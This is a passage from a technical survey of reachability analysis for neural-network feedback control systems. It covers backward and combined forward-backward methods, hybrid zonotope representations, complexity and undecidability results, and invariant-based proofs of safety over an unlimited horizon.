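Goal sets need under-approximations. *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026) computes these for nonlinear plants. The algorithm samples a state that reaches the goal in k steps, then uses a mixed-integer program to find the closest state that might miss the goal. All states closer than that must reach the goal, so they form a ball inside the true backward set. In the one-variable example, a ball centred on 3 has radius 0.8, which gives [2.2, 3.8] again. The algorithm repeats this for many samples and takes the union of the balls. OVERT's bounds allow extra outcomes, so they can only make the balls smaller. The program for k steps back is about k times as large as the program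 for one step.

Other set representations are possible. In *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability*, Zhang, Winn and colleagues (2025) under-approximate backward sets with constrained zonotopes, whose weights must also satisfy linear equations. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) uses hybrid zonotopes, which can consist of separate pieces.

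### FABRIC's backward algorithms

FABRIC combines forward and backward analysis for nonlinear plants with ReLU controllers in discrete time. Its over-approximation algorithm, DRIPY, extends DRIP's refinement to mixed-integer programs. DRIPY starts from the whole operating region, so it does not need control limits. Each pass bounds the plant and network over the current region and computes a smaller box. The algorithm stops when a pass barely reduces the box's volume.

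Akinwande and colleagues compared DRIPY with the earlier mixed-integer method of Rober and colleagues, which they list as HyBReach-MILP. For medium-sized networks, the table gives the time and the volume of the computed set after five steps back from the unsafe set.

| Problem | State variables | HyBReach-MILP | DRIPY, one pass | DRIPY, refined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TORA | 4 | 1.1 s, 0.139 | 2.6 s, 0.157 | 5.2 s, 0.041 |
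| Unicycle | 4 | 4,981 s, 1,700 | 55 s, 151 | 125 s, 42 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 1,903 s, 373,000 | 91 s, 25,700 | 1,060 s, 125 |

The operating region for attitude control has a volume of about 593,000, so HyBReach-MILP ruled out little more than a third of it. It did worse partly because it often hit the limit of 900 seconds per solver call, which loosened its bounds.

For under-approximations, FABRIC looks for a box inside DRIPY's box whose forward image provably lies in the goal. There are three ways of choosing the candidate:

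- SHARP shrinks DRIPY's box towards its centre.
- CRISP samples states, keeps those that provably reach the goal, and fits the largest box it can inside their convex hull.
- CLEAN looks for the largest box that contains none of the failing samples.

BURNS found a set 1.7 times as large as CRISP's on TORA but took nearly four times as long. BURNS found no usable set on the unicycle and attitude problems, while all three new algorithms did. Akinwande and colleagues wrote their own version of BURNS for this comparison, so the original code might do somewhat better.

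### Meeting in the middle

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, outlined the combined method before they had measurements. It divides a horizon of T steps into F forward steps from the initial set and B backward steps from the target:

- To prove that the loop reaches the goal, the forward set at step F must lie inside the under-approximated must set, B steps back from the goal.
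- To prove that it avoids the unsafe set, none of the forward sets up to step F may touch the unsafe set. The forward set at step F must also be disjoint from all the over-approximated may sets from 0 to B steps back, because a trajectory could enter the unsafe set at any of the remaining steps.

The rotating square shows why this can help. Suppose the unsafe set is also a square with half-width 1, and we want to know whether the loop is in it at step 20. Forward analysis alone gives a box with a half-width of 1,024 by then. If the forward and backward analyses meet at step 10, each box has a half-width of only 32, so the tool can prove safety for starting sets that lead much closer to the unsafe set.

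An even division is rarely the best use of computing time, because a backward step usually takes more computation than a forward one. FABRIC's tests therefore used at least three forward steps for every backward step. Akinwande and colleagues compared the combination with forward analysis alone, using the mixed-integer method behind OvertPoly:

| Problem | Hidden neurons | Forward + backward steps | Forward only | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid |
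| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TORA | 3 × 100 | 15 + 5 | 2.2 s | 10.1 s | 6.6 s |
| Unicycle | 500 | 47 + 3 | 1,158 s | 261 s | 260 s |
| Unicycle | 1,000 | 47 + 3 | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |
| Attitude control | 3 × 64 | 8 + 2 | 5,823 s | 7,350 s | 3,459 s |

On the unicycle, FABRIC was 4 to 8 times faster than forward analysis for each property. But a single forward run checks both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each. Counting both runs, FABRIC was 2.2 to 3.7 times faster on the unicycle, about half as fast on attitude control, and far slower on TORA.

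The gain on the unicycle is surprisingly large given that only three of the 50 steps were computed backward. Perhaps the last forward queries, which cover the loosest sets, take most of the time. The baseline, OvertPoly, is also not the fastest forward method, since CLIPPER was far faster on the competition's version of the unicycle.

### Why backward methods have scaled less far

The largest plant in these backward experiments has six state variables, while forward tools have handled plants with 200 and 270, at least with simple dynamics. One reason is that the backward analysis starts from a larger region. In the car-following problem, the follower's starting speed is almost fixed, so a forward tool has to bound the network only over a narrow range of speeds. A backward tool starts from the unsafe set, which contains every combination of positions and speeds with too small a gap. It must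 cover all of these combinations within the operating region, and it cannot use the narrow starting ranges until the final check.

Working backward also makes splitting harder. Many starting sets fix some variables exactly, but an unsafe set rarely does, so a backward tool may have to split every variable.

Backward sets can also grow quickly over a few steps. In the attitude problem, DRIPY's refined set after five steps has about 290,000 times the volume of the unsafe set, which averages to about 8 times the width in each variable. Some of that growth may be real, since sets that shrink as the loop runs forward expand when traced backward, but the experiments do not separate real growth from error.

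Proofs that a loop reaches its goal also require a forward analysis to confirm each candidate set. For attitude control, CRISP took about an hour and a half to go back five steps, and the box it found had 0.07% of the goal's volume. SHARP took about five hours and found a smaller box.

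## Exact reachable sets and the growth of their description

The forward and backward methods above all enclose the state set in a simpler shape at some point. If the plant is linear, the controller is a ReLU network and time is discrete, a tool can instead keep the exact reachable set at every step. No error then accumulates, but the description of the set grows.

Reachable sets can be described exactly in this case because a ReLU network is affine wherever no neuron switches between active and inactive. Within a starting polytope, the states that produce a given pattern of active and inactive neurons satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so they form a smaller polytope, which the loop maps to another polytope. A network with m ReLUs has at most 2ᵐ patterns, so the next reachable set is a union of at most 2ᵐ polytopes. Each of these can split again at the next step, so there can be up to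 2ᵐᵗ polytopes after t steps.

### Three steps of a loop with one neuron

Take the plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) and the controller u = −4·max(x − 0.5, 0). Below 0.5 the neuron is inactive and the state doubles. Above 0.5 the next state is 2 − 2x. If the starting state x₀ lies between 0.2 and 0.6, the pieces are:

| Step | Starting states | State at this step | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 2x₀ | 0.4 to 1 |
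| 1 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 2 − 2x₀ | 0.8 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.25 | 4x₀ | 0.8 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 2 − 4x₀ | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 4x₀ − 2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.25 | 2 − 8x₀ | 0 to 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 8x₀ − 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.375 to 0.5 | 4 − 8x₀ | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 8x₀ − 4 | 0 to 0.8 |

The loop has 2, 3 and 4 pieces after one, two and three steps, out of a possible 2, 4 and 8. If it starts from the whole interval [0, 1], all 8 occur after three steps, and the number doubles with each further step. Yet the reachable set at steps 2 and 3 is [0, 1], so a set with a simple shape can have a long list of pieces.

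This loop is a bad case because it doubles the distance between nearby states. If a controller steers every state into a region where no neuron switches, no new pieces appear.

### Hybrid zonotopes

A tool can avoid listing the pieces by storing the choices that produce them. It starts from a constrained zonotope (a zonotope with linear equations on its weights), which can represent any bounded convex polytope. A hybrid zonotope adds weights that can only be −1 or 1. It contains the points

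c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ + s₁h₁ + … + sₖhₖ

where each β lies between −1 and 1, each s is −1 or 1, and the weights together satisfy a list of linear equations. The vectors g are called continuous generators and the vectors h binary generators. Fixing every s leaves a single constrained zonotope, or nothing if the equations then have no solution. A hybrid zonotope with k binary generators is therefore a union of up to 2ᵏ polytopes.

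One binary generator is enough to encode a ReLU exactly. For an input z between −2 and 2 and an output a, the encoding in Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, becomes

z = 1 − β₁ − β₂ − s, a = 1 − β₂

β₁ + β₃ + s = 1, β₂ + β₄ − s = 1

If s = 1, the last equation requires β₂ + β₄ = 2, so both are 1. The output a is then 0, and z = −1 − β₁ covers the range from −2 to 0. If s = −1, β₁ and β₃ must both be 1, so z and a both equal 1 − β₂, which covers the range from 0 to 2. Together, the two cases give exactly the two branches of the ReLU.

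### How the description grows

Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, encode each ReLU with the same numbers of generators and equations: four continuous, one binary and two equations. They then add one equation per neuron to link its input to the previous layer. The result is a set of all pairs (x, u) in which u is the network's output for x. To take a step, they require x to lie in the current reachable set and apply the plant's linear equation to the pair. With m ReLUs and n state variables, each step adds:

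- 4m continuous generators
- m binary generators
- n + 3m equations

With 50 ReLUs and two state variables, the description of the exact reachable set after 20 steps has 4,000 continuous generators, 1,000 binary generators and 3,040 equations, plus those of the starting set. This compact description can represent up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) polytopes.

*Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) gives an earlier construction whose description grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The construction processes one neuron at a time, splitting the current set into a part where the neuron is active and a part where it is inactive, then joining the two results. Each part carries its own copy of the whole description, so every unstable neuron roughly doubles the number of binary generators. In the worst case, m neurons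 lead to about 2ᵐ binary and 4ᵐ continuous generators. For ten neurons, that is about 1,000 binary and a million continuous generators, compared with 10 and 40 in the later construction, which describes each neuron only once.

Even the earlier construction was fast on a very small problem. Zhang and Xu followed a double integrator for two steps and measured how much larger each computed set was than the exact one:

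| Method | Time | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid zonotope | 0.146 s | 0 |
| List of constrained zonotopes | 0.312 s | 0 |
| Reach-LP | 0.032 s | 3.34 |
| Reach-LP, split starting set | 2.297 s | 0.23 |
| Reach-SDP | 108.77 s | 0.79 |
| Reach-SDP, split starting set | 5,223 s | 0.33 |

### Most combinations are impossible

The actual number of pieces is usually far below the limit. With two inputs, each neuron in a single layer switches along a straight line, and 40 lines cut the plane into at most 821 regions. Later layers can add more because their switching lines bend. Ortiz and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and layers of 20, 10 and 10 neurons, and found that 829 of its roughly 10¹² combinations were possible. But the count rises quickly with the number of inputs. With six inputs, a single layer of 40 neurons can produce about 4.6 million regions.

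The closed-loop example is a double integrator with a 12-neuron controller that has 32 linear pieces. Over five steps from a square of width 0.5, the description of the reachable set has 60 binary generators, but only 8 combinations of their values satisfy the equations. Each combination corresponds to a different sequence of linear control laws.

### The cost moves to the queries

Constructing a hybrid zonotope mostly involves copying and multiplying matrices. Checking whether it is empty or intersects an unsafe set, or computing how far it extends along an axis, requires solving a mixed-integer program.

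To check safety, a tool combines the equations of the reachable set and the unsafe set and adds n equations that make a point in one equal to a point in the other. It then drops the limits on the β weights and minimizes their largest absolute value. If this minimum exceeds 1, the sets do not intersect and the loop is safe at that step. Otherwise, the solution describes a real violation. Because the sets are exact, the check always gives a definite answer if the solver finishes.

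This is essentially the exact symbolic query described earlier, with one binary variable per neuron per step. The 20-step example above produces a program with 1,000 binary variables. Even if only a few combinations of their values are possible, the solver still has to rule out the others. The advantage of the hybrid zonotope is that its set of pairs (x, u) can be reused for any starting set within the range it covers.

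### Exact backward sets

A tool can also compute exact backprojection sets from the same set of pairs, without inverting the network. It keeps the pairs whose next state lies in the target and then drops u. In the one-neuron loop, the states between 0 and 1 that lead into [0, 0.1] form two intervals, [0, 0.05] and [0.95, 1]. A hybrid zonotope can represent their union, whereas a box would have to cover all of [0, 1].

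*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* gives a formula for this step that adds 6m continuous generators, m binary generators and n + 5m equations per step, plus any that describe the operating region. It also encodes limits on the control input exactly, using two extra ReLUs per input.

The paper tests the method on a double integrator whose controller has layers of 10 and 5 neurons. Computing five backward sets took 0.007 seconds, while the mixed-integer safety checks took 0.560 seconds, 80 times as long. The checks proved the loop safe, but BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP both gave false alarms with their default settings.

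In a longer test, a 12-neuron network approximates a damped pendulum. The method produced 50 backward sets in 0.891 seconds, while RPM, a tool that finds the polytopes one by one, took 69.8 seconds. These times overstate the method's advantage, because RPM lists the polytopes explicitly, while the last hybrid zonotope still has 600 unresolved binary choices. The five-step set has 60 binary choices and consists of 31 polytopes. The sets are exact only for the network, not for the pendulum itself.

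### Curved plants and activations

Hybrid zonotopes have only flat faces, so they can't represent the exact reachable sets of most nonlinear plants. Zhang and colleagues enclose each nonlinear function between piecewise linear bounds, using either OVERT or an older technique called special ordered sets. With the same number of breakpoints, the two methods need the same number of binary generators. OVERT's bounds are usually tighter, but they require more continuous generators and equations.

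They tested this on a Duffing oscillator, a two-variable plant with a cubic term, working backward for up to eight steps. The ReLU controller has layers of 10 and 5 neurons. Ten breakpoints for the cubic term add 9 binary generators per step to the network's 15, for a total of 192 over eight steps. Bounding the cubic term again over the smaller set from the first pass greatly reduced the error, but further passes brought no improvement.

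Curved activation functions also need binary generators. In a second test, a tanh controller had two layers of 5 neurons, with each neuron's activation function represented using seven breakpoints. This required 6 binary generators per neuron, or 60 per step for the network, compared with 10 per step for a ReLU network of the same size.

Two papers address other limits of this approach. *Automated Functional Decomposition for Hybrid Zonotope Over-approximations with Application to LSTM Networks* (2025) automatically splits complicated functions into simple ones, and uses this to enclose an LSTM, a network with internal memory, in a hybrid zonotope. In *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes*, Xie, Zhang and Alanwar (2025) combine binary choices with products of weights, so that each piece can have curved sides.

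### Trading exactness for a smaller description

Some binary generators are redundant and can be removed without changing the set. Several methods reduce the description further, but they usually turn the exact set into an over-approximation.

The simplest relaxation lets some of the s weights take any value between −1 and 1. For a single ReLU, this fills in the triangle between its two branches and the line that joins their outer ends. If a tool relaxes every s this way, the set becomes a constrained zonotope and queries about it become linear programs.

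However, the relaxed set can be larger than the convex hull of the exact set. Suppose two neurons receive the same input z between −2 and 2, and the controller subtracts one output from the other. The true result is always 0. If the tool relaxes each neuron separately, one output can be 1 and the other 0 when z = 0, so the computed result ranges from −1 to 1.

In *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes*, Glunt, Robbins and colleagues (2025) call a description of a set sharp if relaxing it gives exactly the convex hull of the set. Sharp descriptions also let exact solvers discard more combinations early. Glunt and colleagues show how to make any hybrid zonotope sharp, but doing so can make the description grow exponentially.

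Zhang and Xu state that their exponentially growing sets always relax to the convex hull. The two-neuron example seems to contradict this. After their method processes the first neuron, the pairs (a₁, z) lie on a bent line from (0, −2) through (0, 0) to (2, 2). Relaxing s fills in the convex hull of this line, which contains (1, 0). The second neuron doesn't move that point, so the relaxed result can still be 1.

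Another option is to solve one of the equations for a continuous weight and substitute the result into the others. This removes one generator and one equation but also drops the limit on that weight. Zhang and Xu choose the weight whose removal adds the least error. In a one-step test with four state variables, their reduced set had an error of 0.08. It took 0.079 seconds to compute, compared with 0.062 seconds for the exact set, so any time saved would have to come from later steps or queries.

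A bounding box gives the smallest description, but computing it requires solving two mixed-integer programs per state variable. *Moving Horizon Estimation of Hybrid Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2026) considers bounding boxes for a related problem, estimating the state of a plant that switches between modes. The description also grows with every update there and needs periodic reduction, but a box loses every link between the state and the mode. In a verification loop, boxing the set every few steps amounts to OVERT's schedule of jumps.

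The method in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) lets the user limit the number of binary generators. It first uses CROWN to find the unstable neurons, the only ones that need a binary generator. It then ranks these neurons across all layers and time steps by the area of their triangle relaxations, which is αβ/2 for an input between −α and β. An input range from −2 to 2 gives an area of 2, while a range of the same width from −0.1 to 3.9 gives only about 0.2. The neurons with the largest areas keep their exact encoding, up to the limit, and the method relaxes the rest.

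Raising the limit never makes the set larger, and the set is exact once the limit covers every unstable neuron. In one example, where a recurrent network with 10 hidden neurons imitates a controlled double integrator, the computed set at step 5 shrinks as the limit rises. A lower limit reduces the number of combinations the solver must search, but it doesn't shorten the description, because each relaxed neuron adds a continuous generator in place of the binary one.

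## Which questions an algorithm can decide

The exact methods above give a definite answer if the solver finishes. Whether an algorithm is guaranteed to finish depends on the question. A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. For a single pass through a ReLU network, it is decidable whether the output can enter a given region, though hard in the worst case. The same is true for a loop with a piecewise-linear plant and a fixed number of steps. With no limit on the number of steps, the question becomes undecidable.

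### One pass through the network

Given a ReLU network and linear inequalities on its input and output, the problem is to decide whether some input satisfies the input inequalities and produces an output that satisfies the output inequalities. This problem is NP-complete. It belongs to NP, so every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every other problem in NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

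Guy Katz and colleagues published this NP-completeness result in 2017 with their verifier Reluplex. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) agrees with the result but identifies a flaw in each half of the proof.

To show membership in NP, Katz and colleagues used the input as the certificate: one guesses an input, runs the network and checks the output. But inputs are real numbers, and they did not limit how many digits an input might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which neurons are active, which takes one bit per neuron. Each ReLU then either passes its input on or outputs 0, so the network becomes linear. The conditions form a linear program, which an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. If the number of ReLUs is bounded, an algorithm can try every activation pattern and still solve the whole problem in polynomial time.

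The longer version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), also supplies the missing limit on the size of the input. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one of polynomial size, so a short input exists.

The hardness proof translates a known hard problem, 3SAT, into a network. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes

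not(x) = 1 − x, or(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 1 − max(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃, 0)

It then adds up the clauses' outputs. If every input is 0 or 1, the sum for m clauses is m exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula. Other inputs can make the sum m even when the formula can't be satisfied. For example, the clauses "X or X or X" and "not X or not X or not X" contradict each other, but both output 1 at x = ½.

Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs by requiring max(ε − x, 0) + max(x + ε − 1, 0) to lie between 0 and a small number ε. But every x from 0 to 1 meets this condition, so it excludes nothing. Sälzer and Lange use a different function:

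bool(x) = max(½ − x, 0) + max(x − ½, 0) − ½

This is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring it to be 0 removes the false solutions. Katz and colleagues later repaired this half of the proof differently, but their extended version still had the flaw in the membership argument.

Verification is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The reduction turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with 2n + m neurons. But NP-hardness describes the worst case, and even very large networks can be tractable if most of their neurons are stable, as noted earlier.

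### A fixed number of steps

Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, extend the result to loops with piecewise-linear plants. They unroll the loop into linked copies, as in the symbolic queries above. This gives a larger problem of the same kind, so deciding whether the loop can be in a target set after a given number of steps is also NP-complete. The problem is NP-hard even for one step, because when the plant only copies the control input into its state, it is the same as the single-network problem.

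Their proof of membership in NP uses the starting state as the certificate, the same argument that Sälzer and Lange later criticised in the Reluplex paper. The same repair works here: one guesses which neurons are active and which piece of the plant's equations applies at each step, then solves a linear program.

The problem size here counts every copy of the network, one for each time step. A horizon of a million steps can be written in seven digits, but the problem then contains a million copies. In a pendulum test by Akintunde and colleagues, each step added about 1,214 constraints and 246 binary variables. One step took 0.06 seconds to solve, and eight steps took between 77 and 150 seconds.

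*Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from the same group, allows each state to have several possible successors. Deciding whether the loop is safe for a fixed number of steps is then coNP-complete, so deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. A starting state and a path form a short certificate of a violation, but a safe loop may have no short proof of safety. Checking specifications that alternate between "some successor" and "every successor" is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

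Nonlinear plants can make even the basic question undecidable. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) states that this happens regardless of the controller, and therefore aims for a sound over-approximation. But if the plant's discrete-time equations are polynomials with rational coefficients and the controller is a ReLU network, Alfred Tarski's algorithm for real polynomials can in principle decide any fixed-horizon question, although the computation would be enormous.

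### Unlimited steps

For an unlimited horizon, the question is whether the loop ever enters the target set. The 2018 paper suggests collecting all states that the loop can reach within n steps, for increasing n, until another step adds nothing. The collection then contains every reachable state. If the loop halves its state at each step, the first step adds nothing when the initial states are [−1, 1], but the procedure never stops when they are [1, 2], because every step adds a smaller interval.

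Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove that no procedure can work for every loop. They use two-counter machines, which are simple computers with two counters that hold whole numbers from 0 upward. A program is a numbered list of instructions:

- INC(i) adds 1 to counter i.
- DEC(i) subtracts 1 from counter i, or leaves it at 0.
- JZ(i, m) jumps to line m if counter i is 0.
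- STOP ends the program and is always the last line.

The machine moves to the next line unless it jumps. Both counters start at 0. These simple machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever reaches STOP.

The proof turns a program with lines 0 to k − 1 into a control loop:

1. The plant's state holds three numbers: the current line p and the two counters c₀ and c₁.
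2. For each line ℓ before STOP, a few neurons compute a = max(1 − |p − ℓ|, 0). For whole numbers, this is 1 if the machine is at line ℓ and 0 otherwise. (Two ReLUs give the absolute value.)
3. A small network, or gadget, carries out each instruction if a = 1 and copies its input if a = 0. For INC(0), it can output p + a and c₀ + a. For DEC(0), it can output p + a and max(c₀ − a, 0). For JZ(0, m), it can compute z = max(a − c₀, 0), which is 1 only if the line is current and the counter is 0, and output p + a + (m − ℓ − 1)z as the next line.
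4. The k − 1 gadgets run in parallel, and at most one changes anything. The network adds their outputs and subtracts the input k − 2 times, which leaves the machine's next state. At STOP no gadget is active, so the state stays the same.
5. The plant copies the control input into its state, so x(t+1) = u(t).

The loop starts at (0, 0, 0) and reaches the target set p = k − 1 exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that decided reachability for all such loops would therefore decide whether any given two-counter program stops, which is impossible.

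The three-line program INC(0), JZ(0, 0), STOP reaches its target in two steps. From (0, 0, 0), the first gadget outputs (1, 1, 0) and the second copies (0, 0, 0). Adding these outputs and subtracting the input once gives (1, 1, 0). At the next step, the first gadget copies (1, 1, 0) and the second outputs (2, 1, 0) because c₀ is not 0, so the loop reaches STOP at (2, 1, 0). If the second line is JZ(1, 0) instead, the machine always jumps back because c₁ stays at 0. The first counter then grows forever, and the loop never reaches the target.

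These two cases are easy to settle by hand, but others can encode difficult mathematics. For example, a two-counter program can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop only if it finds one. Proving that the matching loop never reaches its target is equivalent to proving Goldbach's conjecture.

### How little the proof needs

Schilling and Zimmermann's construction uses a network with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and integer weights, and it starts from a single state. Only the width of the layers grows with the program. To reach the target, one output must equal a fixed number.

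One hidden layer is also enough if the state can have more variables. The construction places the six hidden layers side by side and uses the plant's state to carry values from one to the next. Each step of the old loop then takes seven steps of the new one, six for the hidden layers and one for the output layer. To track these steps, a single 1 moves around a ring of seven extra variables, and the target set includes a condition on this ring so that only every seventh state counts.

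The counters in this proof can grow without limit, but the problem stays undecidable even when the state is restricted to a bounded region. An earlier proof, in the 2021 paper by Akintunde and colleagues, shows this by simulating a Turing machine, a computer with an unlimited tape, and storing the tape as decimal digits. If the cells to the left of the machine's current position contain 1 and 2, nearest first, the loop stores 0.12. Writing a 2 and moving right gives (2 + 0.12)/10 = 0.212. The number of digits can grow without limit while all state variables stay bounded.

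To read a stored symbol, the loop multiplies the number that encodes the tape by 10 and takes the whole-number part. A ReLU network cannot compute the whole-number part of every number, because it is continuous. But the tape uses only the digits 0, 1 and 2, so the fractional part is always below 0.3. This leaves gaps in which the network's output can move from one whole number to the next.

In one version of this proof, the network outputs a constant and a piecewise-linear plant does all the computing. In the other, the network does the computing and the plant only copies. The difficulty therefore comes from repeating a piecewise-linear step without limit, whether the network or the plant performs that step.

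### Finding violations without confirming safety

A question is semi-decidable if some algorithm always answers "yes" when that is the correct answer but may run forever when the answer is "no". With one starting state and exact arithmetic, simulation is such an algorithm for reachability, because it eventually finds the target if the loop reaches it. If the set of starting states is infinite, the algorithm needs a way to check them all at once.

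Schilling and Zimmermann use Büchi automata, machines with finitely many internal states that process infinite strings of symbols. An automaton accepts a string if it passes through certain states infinitely often while processing it. A real number written in binary is an infinite string of symbols, and an automaton can process the digits of several numbers in parallel. Automata can represent linear inequalities, and earlier work showed that they can represent ReLU networks exactly.

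If an automaton can also represent the plant, the algorithm joins k copies of the loop, adds the starting and target sets, and tests whether the resulting automaton accepts any string. It repeats this for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each test finishes, and if the target is reachable, the algorithm eventually detects it. The method covers plants that switch between several linear equations, which can describe some adaptive cruise controls.

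If the loop is safe, the search for violations may run forever. No algorithm can eventually confirm every safe loop. If one could, running it alongside the search would always produce an answer, and the question would be decidable, which it is not. The same argument shows that any sound proof method with checkable proofs fails on some safe loops, since a computer could list all possible proofs and check them one by one.

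### What this means for a particular controller

Undecidability means that no single algorithm can decide safety for every loop, but it is still possible to prove that a particular loop is safe forever. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes VerSAILLE, a method that starts from a rule for control decisions that a theorem prover has shown to keep the plant safe for unlimited time. From this rule, the method derives a condition on a single pass through the network. Any network that meets the condition has the same safety guarantee, as researchers have demonstrated for aircraft collision avoidance. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, by Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, also covers specifications with no time limit, even for agents with memory.

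*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) notes that automated tools usually provide guarantees only over bounded horizons and that their performance falls quickly as the horizon grows. For piecewise-linear loops, verification over any fixed horizon is decidable, so this decline comes from accumulated error and computing time rather than undecidability.

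Trained controllers also differ from the networks in these proofs, which simulate computers. A controller that steers every state towards an equilibrium inside the safe region may have a simple proof of safety, often an invariant set.

### Finite precision

Both undecidability proofs need exact numbers of unlimited size or precision. If the computer rounds every state to a fixed number of bits, the loop has finitely many states. A deterministic loop must then eventually return to an earlier state and cycle from there, so an algorithm can in principle decide the question by following every starting state until a state repeats. But six state variables of 32 bits each, as in a rounded version of the car-following problem, give 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, states. Even three such variables give about 8 × 10²⁸, and checking a billion states per second would take 2.5 trillion years.

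This argument also requires the plant's state to be rounded, and a physical plant's state is not. Rounding only the network's calculations does not make the general question decidable, because in one version of the Turing machine proof the network outputs a constant, and rounding the network changes nothing there.

Verifying a single pass is also hard in finite precision. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, prove that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with a fixed number of bits. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) had concluded from a PSPACE-hardness proof that rounded networks are harder to verify than exact ones. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the PSPACE-hardness to the 2020 paper's richer specifications, which can refer to individual bits. Their own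 results suggest that this is only part of the reason, because the problem is NP-complete even with such specifications if the precision is fixed. The PSPACE-hardness applies when the number of bits is a separate part of the input.

Rounding also affects whether a proof holds for the network that runs on a computer. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs on which rounding makes a network violate robustness claims that a complete verifier had made. A decision procedure for exact arithmetic is therefore sound for the network as it runs only if it also allows for rounding error.

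## Proving safety for unlimited time

No algorithm can decide for every closed loop whether it is safe over an unlimited horizon, but a finite computation can prove many loops safe. It has to find an invariant set that contains every starting state and no unsafe ones. A tool that computes reachable sets step by step can look for such a set by comparing each new reachable set with the earlier ones.

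### When a new set fits inside an earlier one

Suppose a tool takes concrete steps, so that S(t+1) always contains F(S(t)), and finds that S(k) lies inside an earlier set S(j). Let U be the union of S(j), S(j+1), …, S(k−1). The loop can never leave U:

- A state in S(i) with i below k−1 moves into S(i+1), which is part of U.
- A state in S(k−1) moves into S(k), which lies inside S(j) and therefore inside U.

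Every trajectory from the initial set is in S(j) at step j and stays in U from then on. If none of the sets S(0) to S(k−1) touches the unsafe set, the loop is safe forever. The same argument works if S(k) fits inside the union of all the earlier sets but not inside any single one. In that case, U is the union of S(0) to S(k−1).

*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) applies this test to networks that choose between a few fixed actions, such as accelerating and braking. Whether the search ends can depend on the shape of the sets. In one problem, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. Boxes are too loose and soon include a collision. Octagons, which also bound sums and differences of variables, bound the gap between the cars tightly enough to exclude a collision. But they also bound the cars' positions, which increase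 forever, so no new set ever fits inside the earlier ones. The search ends in a proof when it uses a hand-chosen template that bounds the gap but not the positions. The networks in these experiments had two hidden layers of up to 64 neurons.

### A containment that proves nothing

The proof above requires S(j+1) to contain every state reachable in one step from S(j). A symbolic query from the initial set doesn't guarantee this. It only ensures that each S(t) contains the states reachable from X₀ in t steps, and the other states in S(j) may lead to states outside S(j+1).

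A variant of the rotating square shows how this can go wrong. The initial set is the square with half-width 1, and each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and enlarges it by 5%. Exact queries from the start give a box of half-width 1.05√2 ≈ 1.48 at step 1 and 1.05² ≈ 1.10 at step 2. The step 2 box lies well inside the step 1 box, yet every trajectory except the one at the origin spirals outward without limit.

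When queries start from the initial set X₀, they prove safety for unlimited time only if a later set is contained in X₀ itself. If S(k) lies inside X₀, every starting state is back in X₀ after k steps and the same bounds apply again. In the example, 1.10 is more than 1, so the test correctly fails. If each step instead shrinks the state by 10%, the box has half-width 1.27 at step 1 and 0.81 at step 2, which puts it back inside X₀. The loop is then safe forever if both boxes are safe. Concrete steps would never prove this, because their boxes grow by 27% at every step.

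*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) proves a simple version of Pong safe for unlimited time by showing that the ball always returns to its set of starting states within a fixed number of steps. The controller is a decision tree rather than a neural network.

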